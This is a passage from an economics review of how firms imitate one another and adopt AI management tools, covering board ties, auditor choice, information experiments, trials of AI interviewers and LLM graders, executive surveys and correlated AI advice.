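Firms in different industries are less likely to face the same shocks, so it is easier to recognise when one has influenced another. Westphal, Seidel and Stewart (2001), in *Second-Order Imitation*, studied large American companies that shared board members. Most of these ties link firms in different industries, where copying the content of a decision would often make little sense. For example, a pharmaceutical company has no reason to match a cosmetics company's research budget. But if the cosmetics company sets its budget by looking at its competitors, a director who sits on both boards may bring that method to the pharmaceutical company, which may then start to match its own competitors' budgets.

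Firms can copy a way of making decisions from each other, which Westphal and colleagues call second-order imitation. They tested for it using several years of company records and a survey about how the firms made decisions. If a firm had board ties to companies in other industries that imitated their competitors' business strategy, it was likely to imitate its own competitors' strategy. It was also likely to imitate its competitors' acquisitions and executive pay, so the habit carried over from strategy to other decisions.

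A shock to the cosmetics industry can't easily explain why a pharmaceutical company begins to follow other pharmaceutical companies. But board ties aren't random. A cautious company may prefer directors from other cautious companies, and both may watch their competitors closely without either having influenced the other. If the finding does reflect influence, directors could help AI practices spread between industries without recommending any particular tool. A director who has heard one board ask what its competitors are doing about AI would only have to ask another company's board the same question.

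### Choosing a new auditor after Arthur Andersen

Barnett and colleagues studied the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, because this outside event forced many firms to make the same kind of choice at once. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients needed a new auditor within months.

If firms under uncertainty copy their peers, Andersen's former clients should have moved to their rivals' auditors. The theory of competitive exclusion predicts the opposite, because it holds that organisations competing for the same resources drive each other away. Auditors see a client's major customers, investment plans and research, so a firm that shares an auditor with a rival runs some risk of this information leaking to the rival.

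The sample consisted of 527 former clients that moved to one of the four remaining large auditors between October 2001 and August 2002. The researchers defined a firm's rivals as the three next larger and three next smaller firms in its industry, measured by assets. If an auditor already served one of a firm's smaller rivals, the odds that the firm would choose it were 17.5% lower, which would reduce a 25% chance to about 22%. Whether an auditor served a larger rival or the industry's leaders made no significant difference, so nothing suggested that firms sought out their rivals' auditors.

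The researchers then looked at 3,073 firms that the large auditors served in 2002, about 5% of which changed auditor in 2003. The odds of leaving were 61% higher for firms whose auditor had just taken on a larger rival from Andersen, while the arrival of a smaller rival had no significant effect. Barnett and colleagues interpret this as larger firms pushing out smaller ones.

Both main effects are significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for avoidance is modest. The study also provides evidence against firms copying their nearest rivals or their industry's leaders, but not against firms copying the most common choice in their industry. Firms preferred auditors with a large share of their industry's business, and a share 10 percentage points higher raised the odds of selection by roughly 10% to 12%. The researchers reasonably treat market share as a measure of expertise, but copying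 the most common choice would have produced the same result.

These firms were also choosing among four similar suppliers of a service they had to have. A manager who doubts whether AI should rank job applicants at all faces a different kind of uncertainty. Retailers could copy each other's decision to use screening software and still avoid each other's vendors, for fear that a vendor would use one client's data to improve the tool for another. Counting firms by product would then suggest exclusion, even though the total number using any product would suggest imitation.

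Firms may also prefer to learn from companies they don't compete with. Barnett and colleagues cite a study in which benchmarking teams at a large financial services firm tended not to choose competitors as models.

### Telling firms what their competitors do

An experiment can rule out shared shocks. If researchers tell randomly chosen firms how many of their competitors have adopted a technology, the informed and uninformed firms face the same taxes, wages and vendors on average. Any systematic difference between their plans must come from the information.

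Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran such an experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms, as part of a Bank of Italy survey in early 2025. Each firm estimated what share of companies of its size and sector used AI, robotics or both. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. Finally, all firms predicted their competitors' adoption by 2027 and stated their own plans.

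In the uninformed group, 93% of firms underestimated their competitors' adoption of these technologies by at least 2.5 percentage points, and the average error was about 25 points. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. The estimated effects on plans to use AI were small and not significant, with an increase of 2.1 points for predictive AI and a decrease of 0.2 points for generative AI.

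Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (*Innovation without borders?*) ran a similar experiment in twelve EU countries in late 2025, using a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The 3,316 firms estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy combined. The researchers then told half of the firms the actual figures. Firms had again guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for their own country and 7 for the three countries combined.

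This time the information did affect plans for AI. Uninformed firms expected to devote 8.33% of their investment over the next twelve months to AI, and informed firms 10.13%.

The informed firms heard two figures at once, so this comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, the researchers used the fact that the same figures surprise some firms more than others. Suppose two firms both underestimate AI investment in their own country by 20 points and already know the foreign figure. One is told the true figures and raises its forecast of domestic adoption by 8 points, while the other is told nothing and doesn't change its forecast. If the informed firm then plans to put 4 points more of its investment into AI, each extra point of expected domestic adoption has added half a point to that share. Other firms were wrong mainly about the foreign figure, so the researchers could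 estimate the two effects separately.

Each extra point of expected domestic adoption added 0.570 points to a firm's own expected AI investment rate. The estimate for foreign adoption was −0.224, which is not significantly different from zero. The information raised expected domestic adoption by 4.3 points and expected foreign adoption by 3.3, so together the two estimates imply an increase of about 1.7 points in the investment rate (4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224), close to the observed 1.8.

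The weak response to foreign firms gives some reason to doubt that firms copy prestigious leaders. Baumann and colleagues chose Germany, France and Italy because these large economies seemed the most likely foreign examples to influence firms. In all twelve countries, firms on average believed that these three were ahead of their own country, although the average rate in the three was lower than in six of the twelve. Yet firms showed no sign of following them. This finding also lends some support to researchers who treat similar adoption rates in different countries as the result of a shared shock, though the experiment didn't test reactions to American firms.

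### Why plans for AI moved in one experiment only

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. The Italian firms stated whether they would use AI by 2027, while the firms in the twelve-country experiment stated how much of their investment would go to AI. When Baumann and colleagues checked whether firms expected to invest in AI at all, they found no significant effect either. Even without the information, 78% of firms expected to invest something. Neither experiment clearly shows that news about competitors leads non-adopters to adopt AI, and the twelve-country experiment mainly shows that firms plan to spend more on it.

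The experiments also gave firms different information. The Italian firms learned the combined share of competitors that used AI or robotics, which a metalworking company may reasonably take to mean robots. The firms in the later experiment learned a figure for AI alone, so that experiment is a much better test of how firms respond to competitors' use of AI.

The Italian experiment may also have missed a real effect. Its margin of error allows for an increase of up to 7.4 points in plans for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, so the effect on AI could be about as large as the effect on robotics. The Italian survey also covers only firms with at least 20 employees, while more than half of the firms in the twelve-country experiment had fewer than 15. In the twelve-country experiment, firms with lower turnover reacted more strongly to domestic competitors, although that estimate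 is unreliable.

Cullen and colleagues suggest two other reasons. About half of the uninformed Italian firms already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. And since many firms were only experimenting with AI, learning that a competitor used it was a weaker reason to act than learning that a competitor used robots extensively. The Harvard Business School AI Institute expected the response to spread to AI as the technology matured. But the twelve-country experiment found a response within the same year, when only 9% of firms reported significant use of AI, so firms evidently don't wait for a technology to become established before reacting to their competitors. Differences in what firms learned and had to state seem a better explanation.

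Neither experiment provides a number that a forecaster can use directly in a model of contagion. In Italy, each extra point in the share of competitors expected to use AI or robotics raised the chance that a firm planned to use robots by 0.704 points. This effect can't be compounded over successive rounds of imitation, because firms were responding to the use of either technology, while the estimate covers only their plans for robotics. A forecaster who compounded it anyway, assuming that every firm responded this way, would predict that an initial increase of one point eventually grows to 1 / (1 − 0.704), or about 3.4 points. The 0.570 estimate can't be compounded either, because it links the share of competitors that invest in AI to the share of a firm's investment that goes to AI, and larger investments by existing adopters don't raise the number of adopters.

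### Plans, motives and what the experiments leave open

Both experiments measured what firms said they would do. A manager who hears that competitors are ahead may name a higher figure out of embarrassment, then forget about it or fail to get the money. Cullen and colleagues doubt that their respondents were simply giving the answer that seemed expected, because such respondents should have raised their plans for AI as well as for robots. That argument doesn't apply to the later experiment, where plans for AI did rise. There, it is more reassuring that firms didn't respond to the foreign figure, since embarrassment could have led them to raise their plans after seeing either figure. Only later data on actual spending can settle the matter. The registration of the Italian trial, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, includes a plan to ask some of the firms a year later whether they had adopted AI.

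*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports an experiment that followed firms in a large German survey for a year. Menkhoff's registered design, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), called for three groups of about 2,000 firms each: one would get no information, one would hear about studies showing that generative AI raises productivity, and one would learn the adoption rate in its industry. The information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. A year later, firms that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI, but only if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. Respondents without that authority may have learned just as much but couldn't act on it.

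Even a measured change in conduct wouldn't reveal the motive. The model that Baumann and colleagues use shows why. If foreign firms are left out, a firm's best level of investment is

*k* = (1 − λ) × expected return on the technology + λ × expected investment by other firms,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the complementarity. When a firm hears that more competitors have invested, it may raise its estimate of the return, because those competitors presumably had reasons. This is learning. It will also expect competitors to invest more in future, and will want to keep up. This is competition. The information can change both terms at once. The researchers asked firms how many competitors they expected to invest, but not what return they expected from AI, so they can't tell how much of the change in *k* came from each. A firm that invests because its board wants it to look modern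 would also respond to the second term, so a concern for legitimacy would look like a larger λ. The experiments therefore show that firms respond to each other's adoption, but not whether they respond sensibly.

Both teams tried to separate learning from competition by comparing markets. A firm with no competitors could still learn from similar firms elsewhere, but it would have nobody to keep up with. If competition matters, firms in less concentrated markets should respond more to other firms' adoption. In the twelve-country experiment, the effect of expected domestic adoption was larger in less concentrated markets (0.803) than in more concentrated ones (0.418), though the first figure is statistically uncertain. In Italy, the estimated effect on plans for robotics was larger in more concentrated markets, but the difference was not significant. These comparisons leave the question open,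 although the Italian result suggests that competition is not the only reason firms respond.

Menkhoff found clearer signs of both learning and competition. After finding out how common AI was in their industry, firms that already used it cut their prices, which looks like a response to competition. Firms that didn't yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business. That optimism is hard to explain by fear of falling behind and fits better with learning that a useful technology was within reach.

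The most direct test for blind copying would be to tell firms that competitors had adopted AI and been disappointed, but none of the three experiments did this. A firm that was learning would respond by planning to use less AI, while one that copied for legitimacy would care mainly about how many others had adopted it. Until someone runs such a test, a forecaster can assume that firms will react to adoption by similar firms in their own country, but not that bad results will stop them from copying.

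### Hiring for the same skills as everyone else

Firms can also copy the skills that their competitors hire for. Masi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AI skill herding and capital investment*, measured how closely the AI skills in firms' job advertisements and among their staff matched those of their peers, and compared this herding with the equity investment the firms attracted. On its own, herding was not reliably linked to more investment and may even have been linked to less.

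The result depended on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, acquire and apply outside knowledge. In the researchers' example, a firm attracts $1 million in investment a year and is close to centres of AI expertise. Herding is associated with about $630,000 more investment if the firm has strong scientific and technical staff, and about $510,000 less if it lacks them. Firms that herded and already had AI patents attracted between $50,000 and $130,000 more on average.

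Masi and colleagues found the gain when they measured herding from job advertisements, but not when they measured it from employee profiles. They conclude that investors reward a firm's advertised intentions if its existing staff make them believable. However, *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract that shares three authors with that paper, reports the same $630,000 gain using a measure based on employee profiles. The two accounts therefore conflict on whether investors respond to the hiring that firms advertise or to the staff they already have, which is the most important question for legitimacy.

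The study also faces the problem that the experiments were designed to avoid. When investors are enthusiastic about AI, firms with good engineers near an AI hub may raise more money and also advertise for the same skills as their peers, even if the hiring didn't attract the money. If it did, that still wouldn't show that the firms became more productive, because a firm could attract investment by copying its competitors' job advertisements long before anyone knew whether the new staff were useful.

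## How strong the evidence for AI management tools is, and whether its weakness has slowed adoption

A firm can grade the evidence for an AI decision tool before it can tell whether the tool works. The common kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are vendor claims, satisfaction surveys, before-and-after comparisons, randomised trials and independent validation in the adopter's own setting.

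Vendors often describe their procedures but leave out the results. HireVue, which sells interview software, advertises fairness reviews before deployment, annual independent audits and AI scores that refer to defined examples of behaviour. Even if these claims are true, a buyer also needs to know how much better high scorers do in the job than low scorers, and how many people that figure is based on.

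Satisfaction surveys measure whether people like a tool. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that applicants' approval doesn't prove that a tool predicts performance, complies with the law or leads to equal outcomes. It cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. Their opinion might have improved just as much if the manager had upheld every rejection.

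A before-and-after comparison at least measures results. Suppose 40% of a retailer's new staff left within three months last year, the retailer then bought a screening tool, and this year only 30% left. The tool may have caused the drop, but the retailer probably bought it because last year was unusually bad, so the figure might have fallen anyway. Staff would also have had less reason to leave if other jobs had become scarcer.

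A randomised trial deals with both problems, because a bad year or a weak job market affects both groups of applicants equally. The result still applies only to the jobs, applicants and version of the tool in the trial, so a retailer can't be sure a tool that worked for a call centre will work in its shops.

To find out, the retailer needs someone with no stake in the sale to test the tool on the retailer's own applicants. Few firms hire enough people to do this well. Suppose 30% of new staff leave within six months and the tool would reduce this to 25%. The retailer would need about 1,250 hires in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 in each group, it would have the same chance only if the tool reduced the share to about 14%. Most firms therefore have to rely on other people's trials, which is a good reason to pay attention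 to what other firms do.

### Trials of AI interviewers

The largest of the recent trials tested AI that conducts job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

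Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI, an increase of 12%. The share who started the job was 18% higher in the AI group, and the share still employed a month later was 17% higher.

Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still have it after a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. These results make it less likely that recruiters, who knew which interviews the AI had conducted, were just more generous to those applicants. If they had been, the extra offers should have gone to weaker applicants, who would be less likely to start the job and stay.

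The firm's own recruiters predicted the AI's effects poorly. In a survey after the trial, only 15% predicted that it would lead to more offers, while 36% predicted fewer. Nearly half expected its hires to be less likely to stay. A firm that had polled its recruiters instead of running a trial would probably have rejected the tool.

The AI also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm, though this doesn't affect the randomisation.

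The trial is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The AI gathered information and people made the judgements, so the trial provides little evidence about software that ranks or rejects applicants. One month is also a short time to judge a hire, even in an industry where up to 60% of staff leave each year, by one American estimate.

In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested an AI interviewer that talks to applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rates each relevant skill on a four-point scale and writes a report for the recruiter. In the first of two experiments, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job completed the interview, and the researchers randomized whether the recruiter saw the report. Hiring managers, who didn't know about the experiment, then interviewed the applicants on the recruiters' shortlists. They passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of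 those chosen without it.

The estimated difference of 17.5 percentage points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34 points. In the second experiment, which began with 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job, the difference was 20 points, but the confidence interval included zero. The researchers had no data on how the new staff performed. They showed that the result of one interview helps to predict the result of another, which could happen if fluent talkers do well in both. Two of the four researchers work for micro1, the company that makes the tool.

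The tool seems to catch applicants who exaggerate their skills. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who assessed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on whether an applicant had a skill.

### A test of a tool already in wide use

Independent validation is much rarer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test of a commercial tool that scores recorded interviews. In 2024 the researchers advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received about 3,300 applications. The tool and a group of professional recruiters separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. A year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had found a new job or role.

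About 44% had. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be among them, compared with 3.9 points for the same difference in the recruiters' score. When the researchers used both scores together, the figures were 6.8 points for the AI's score and only 0.9 for the recruiters', so the recruiters' score added almost no information to the AI's. The difference in how well the two scores predict this outcome is significant only at the 10% level, but it is clearer for whether applicants held a senior position.

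The AI score predicted who found a new job better than the recruiters' score did, but it still explained only about 2% of the variation.

The recruiters' scores had familiar flaws. Recruiters who scored an applicant's first answer highly tended to score the other four highly too, with correlations between scores above 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for the AI. Their scores also drifted over the day and became less predictive.

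Finding a job somewhere doesn't show that a person would do well in a particular one, and confident speakers may be better at finding jobs. The recorded format also reduced the share of applicants who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 for a live online interview, and it put off many of the most qualified. An employer could therefore choose more accurately from a worse set of applicants, and the study doesn't show whether the employer's hires would be better overall.

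### Language models as graders

A firm can also ask a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to rank résumés or mark interview answers. The evidence that this works is weaker. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman and Shen, 2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the résumé of the better-qualified candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one instead of abstaining.

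*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) examined nine models from the GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini families scoring interview answers. Their 4,600 ratings clustered so heavily that a five-point scale had only as much variety as a two-point one. The same model also gave inconsistent ratings when it repeated the task.

The commercial tool in the experiment by Avery and colleagues did the opposite, spreading its scores more widely than the recruiters did. A firm therefore can't use a good result for one kind of AI scoring to justify another. A model must mark the same answer consistently to be very accurate, but consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because the model may give the same wrong mark every time.

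Results on fairness differ in a similar way. In Avery and colleagues' shortlists of the top 10% of applicants, men made up 42% of the AI's list and 63% of the recruiters', and the AI's list also had more Black and Hispanic applicants. But *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, in a study of tools employers already use, bias affected over a quarter of applications from Black job seekers.

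Some of the better evidence on job outcomes concerns older, simpler software. Aka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which managers who overrode an algorithm's scoring of a job test hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have chosen. This finding is a good reason to take algorithmic hiring seriously, but it doesn't show that language models choose employees well.

| Study | AI tested | Evidence | Main outcome |
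|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Voice interviewer, spring 2025 | Randomised trial; 53,660 applications in the AI and human groups | Offers, job starts and one-month retention |
| Aka and colleagues | Interviewer that grades skills, first reported in 2025 | Two randomised trials; two researchers from the vendor | Passing a later human interview |
| Avery and colleagues | Commercial interview scorer, 2024 | Comparison with recruiters on 1,019 interviews | New job with any employer within a year |
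| *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* | GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini models, by July 2026 | Audit outside any firm; 4,600 ratings | Consistency of scores |

### Rating staff and planning shifts

None of these studies tested software that rates employees or plans their shifts, and their results don't carry over to it. Even a weak score can help an interviewer, who knows almost nothing about an applicant, but this software has to add to the much greater knowledge of a manager who has worked with someone for three years.

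Managers' ratings are also a poor standard for testing such software. Research that Avery and colleagues cite found that evaluators avoid extreme scores, and that these compressed ratings correlate only weakly with objective performance. A tool whose scores match managers' ratings may therefore reproduce their mistakes. The software's ratings can also change the behaviour they measure. If call centre staff learn that the software counts calls, they may shorten each call to make more of them, and the software will record an improvement.

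A convincing trial would give the tool to randomly chosen teams and measure something the tool doesn't record, such as complaints or resignations. Scheduling software should be easier to test, because a retailer with 200 shops could introduce it in half of them and compare sales, absences and staff turnover. Without a trial like this, a forecaster should treat the quality of these tools as unknown rather than poor.

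On strategy, Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment in which AI business advice had uneven effects on entrepreneurs' revenues and profits. An average across all users would hide these differences, and firms that copy successful adopters may get the opposite result.

### What executives report

Much of the debate about whether AI benefits firms relies on a survey of executives reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. The abstract describes "nine-in-ten reporting no impact on employment or productivity". The exact share reporting no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, was 89%. An earlier abstract gave the figure as "more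 than 80 percent", so both figures are in circulation.

These figures cover all firms, including the 31% that didn't use AI. If none of those firms reported an effect, about 16% of the firms that used AI reported one (11 out of 69).

Most of the effects that executives reported were positive, and the average across all firms was a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. This average is rough because executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted any effect below 5% as 2.5% and any effect above it as 7.5%. Executives would probably also miss a gain of half a per cent over three years, since prices and demand move sales per employee by far more, so "no impact" is best read as no impact large enough to notice.

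The executives on the American and British panels forecast their own firms' sales and employment quite accurately a year ahead, so they know their businesses, but this doesn't show that they can separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened. The survey is closer to a well-informed opinion poll than to a trial. It also covers every kind of AI, most commonly text generation, which 41% of firms used, and none of its results are specific to AI decision tools.

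Evidence from Italian company accounts is more favourable to AI. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that AI raised labour productivity and profitability. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how adopters changed with how other firms changed over the same period. This accounts for any lasting advantage adopters already had, but they may have been about to grow anyway. Only about 10% of Italian firms used AI in 2024, and these early adopters may have been the ones with the most to gain.

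### The J-curve in large American companies

Productivity gains from a new technology can arrive late. Suppose a firm with 100 employees adopts an AI tool, and five of them spend a year organising data, training colleagues and redesigning work. Output falls by 5% with the same number of employees, so measured productivity also falls by 5%. If the redesigned work later lets everyone produce 8% more than before, productivity rises above its starting point. Economists call this fall and rise the productivity J-curve because it looks like a J on a chart.

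*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) recounts that Brynjolfsson and co-authors proposed the J-curve in 2021 to explain why heavy investment in AI had produced so little visible return. McElheran and co-authors later found a similar pattern in American manufacturing. Firms that introduced industrial AI ran into bottlenecks at first, and productivity improved as they invested in data, training and new processes.

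Yu and colleagues used annual reports from 2016 to 2025 to score how deeply S&P 500 firms had adopted AI, then looked for a J-curve. The share of firms that used AI in production or more deeply rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the firms with deep integration.

Their main result is that, outside the technology sector, firms piloting AI had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than they would have had without AI, while firms with deep integration had margins 12.6 points higher. These estimates compare each firm with itself in other years and with other firms in the same year. Technology companies showed no initial dip, and those with deep integration had margins about 5 points higher.

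The evidence for both parts of the curve is weak. When the researchers compared firms only with others in their sector in the same year, the dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer significant. The rise remained, but it rests on only 19 non-technology firms, a group so small that the researchers call a simple comparison of its average margins "not meaningful". In a separate result, deep integration outside technology was associated with a 23% lower market value relative to assets, but the estimate fell to 13% when the researchers excluded two firms that had run into unrelated trouble, Align Technology and Paycom.

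Yu and colleagues conclude that AI adoption has no significant association with productivity. But outside the technology sector, revenue per employee was about 4% lower among firms exploring or piloting AI than among firms without it, and about the same among firms with deep integration. Productivity therefore seems to fall and then recover, without rising above its starting point. Firms may also turn to AI when their sales are already weak, and the researchers state that their results are correlations.

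### Did the better-supported tools spread faster?

The adoption figures are too poor to show whether the AI tools with the best evidence spread fastest. Aka and colleagues cite sources for the claim that more than 90% of employers have adopted some form of AI-assisted hiring. Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of American firms, and 94% to 98% of the Fortune 500, have done so. But the Census Bureau found that only 18% of American firms used AI for any purpose in December 2025. The higher figures probably describe mainly large employers and include older software that filters applications by keyword. Some date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

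Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies already used the AI interview platform that Avery and colleagues tested in 2024. The results came out in 2026. The tool predicted who would find a job better than the recruiters did, but those companies can't have learned this from the study before they bought it. They may have had good results in their own trials, but few outsiders could have known about them.

Adoption does match the evidence for text generation. It is the most common use of AI in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, who also cite a randomised experiment in which ChatGPT made people more productive at writing tasks. But text generation is also cheap, and anyone can try it on a letter, see the result within a minute and judge the draft without a formal trial. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on an AI tool's advice, however, may never find out whether the advice was good.

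Better evidence would probably speed up adoption somewhat, as Menkhoff's experiment in Germany suggests. Weak evidence may therefore have kept some firms from adopting AI tools, though large companies bought them anyway.

### Better-managed firms adopt more AI

*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used an official UK survey that scores firms on structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets. Firms with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2023. Among firms that didn't yet use it, those with higher scores were more likely to plan to. This suggests that AI isn't purely a fashion, because one might expect a fashion to attract badly run firms at least as often as well-run ones.

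The researchers measured management three years before AI adoption, so AI can't have caused the better scores. The scores didn't predict the use of robots, specialised equipment or specialised software, so well-managed firms weren't just buying more of every technology. They did predict the use of cloud computing, but less strongly than they predicted the use of AI.

The most useful practices were those for monitoring performance. This fits informed choice very well, since a firm that already tracks how long new staff stay can tell whether a hiring tool makes a difference. Firms with several sites were also more likely to use AI if they left product development decisions to the sites. The researchers suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting where AI would help.

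But fashion could also explain the results. Targets and performance indicators are themselves management practices that spread from firm to firm through consultants and business schools. A high score may partly measure how readily a firm adopts whatever good managers are supposed to do, which in 2023 increasingly included using AI. The contrast with robots doesn't rule this out, because robots were no longer new by then. Coyle and colleagues themselves say the pattern may partly reflect AI's novelty.

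The two explanations differ over what firms will do with tools that fail after they buy them. Firms that chose AI because they could measure its effects should drop these tools, while firms that followed fashion should keep them as long as AI is popular. The British data cover only adoption, so they can't show which of these happened.

### Why the evidence is weak

Some AI management tools probably don't help, such as language models that can't reliably pick the better résumé. That the tools don't help is the simplest explanation for the weak evidence, but it isn't true of all of them. In the trial in the Philippines, the AI interviewer improved several outcomes the firm cared about.

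A tool can also work without noticeably changing a firm's overall results. Suppose recruitment makes up 1% of a company's costs, and an AI interviewer cuts that by a third. Total costs fall by about 0.3%. That is a large saving for the recruitment department, but the chief executive could still truthfully report no impact on productivity. This may explain much of the contrast between favourable trials and the survey of executives.

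The gains may still be coming. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they report for the last three. British executives raised their forecast from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025. However, almost any disappointing result fits the early part of a J-curve, so the theory is only useful with a deadline for the gains to appear. These forecasts provide one: if executives still report almost no effect at the end of 2028, delay will be a much less convincing explanation.

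The studies also lag behind the technology. Avery and colleagues tested a tool from 2024, and Jabarian and Henkel tested one from spring 2025. The executives described a period that began around the time ChatGPT appeared. Even the July 2026 audit used models that are no longer the best available. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the older results may understate what they can do.

This lag is hard to avoid. Avery and colleagues received their first applications in April 2024, followed the applicants for a year and published in March 2026. By the time researchers have measured how people do in their jobs and published the results, vendors have usually replaced the software. Favourable results go out of date too, because a new model may behave differently from the one that passed the trial.

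But more capable models may not be enough. GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries marked inconsistently, which suggests that better general abilities hadn't produced reliable graders by mid-2026. Only new trials can show whether they have since.

### First adoption and depth of use

Weak evidence doesn't seem to have slowed first adoption much. In the UK, the share of firms in the executives' survey that used some form of AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year, while 89% reported no effect on productivity. Large companies took up AI interview scoring before independent researchers had compared it with recruiters. The cascade model predicts roughly this pattern, since weak private evidence hardly delays a herd. Cheap subscriptions would have the same effect without a herd, because a firm that can cancel next year doesn't need much proof. The data can't rule out that AI would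 have spread even faster with strong evidence, because nobody can observe that case.

Firms' use of AI is often shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. In the S&P 500, only 11% of firms had integrated AI deeply by 2025. Among the banks, Yu and colleagues scored 85% as having put AI into particular products or processes without yet stressing any financial results, and none as having integrated it deeply.

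Caution about weak evidence would produce this pattern. A firm can reverse a pilot, but a firm that has rebuilt its hiring around a tool has much more to lose if the tool fails. Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which it is best to adopt a risky new technology slowly at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster. In such a model, shallow use in 2025 would be sensible even for a technology that eventually becomes dominant.

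But firms may also go slowly because they lack usable data, staff don't trust the tools, or departments disagree about who is responsible for mistakes. These problems would keep use shallow even if the evidence were excellent. British executives increased their own use from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year, before most of them had seen any gain in productivity. Weak evidence has probably slowed deep use more than first adoption, but no study has separated its effect from the ordinary difficulty of changing how a firm works.

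## When AI advice steers firms towards the same practices

Firms can grow alike without copying each other if they take advice from the same source. Suppose two furniture retailers that have never heard of each other ask the same chatbot whether to centralise their purchasing. If both get the same answer and follow it, they become more alike.

Developers train their models on much the same text, including much the same praise for certain management ideas. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper, attributes both the good and the bad performance of language models to their sensitivity to how often things appear in that text. A model is therefore more likely to suggest an idea recommended in thousands of articles than one that worked in a few factories but that nobody wrote about. When a manager leaves part of a question open, the model fills the gap with a default, usually a common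 one. Managers who ask similar questions then get similar recommendations, and if they follow them, their firms make similar choices.

Firms may get similar advice even if they use models from different suppliers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. When asked where to put $10,000, the models chose an index fund in 98% of the answers that named anything. When told to avoid the obvious answer, they mostly gave the same second answer. Collier found that the answer changed when the user provided information nobody else supplies, such as specific details about their situation. A company that gives a model its own figures may therefore get different advice than its competitors do.

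Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which may explain part of this. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If a firm asks a second leading model to check the first, the second may therefore make the same mistake.

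### A hundred firms and one model

Suppose 100 firms must choose between two strategies, one of which is better for all of them. In one industry, each firm judges independently and is right 70% of the time. In another, every firm follows the same model, which is also right 70% of the time. On average, 70 firms choose well in either industry. With independent judgements, the number is between 61 and 79 in about 96% of cases, and the chance that most firms are wrong is less than one in 10,000. With one model, there is a 30% chance that all 100 firms are wrong.

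Correlated judgements can matter even when firms use different models. If 100 firms each have a 70% chance of choosing well, and the correlation between any two firms' judgements is ρ, the standard deviation of the number that choose well is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 + 99ρ)).

| Correlation between firms' judgements | Average number that choose well | Standard deviation | Number of independent firms whose success rate would vary as much |
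|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 70 | 4.6 | 100 |
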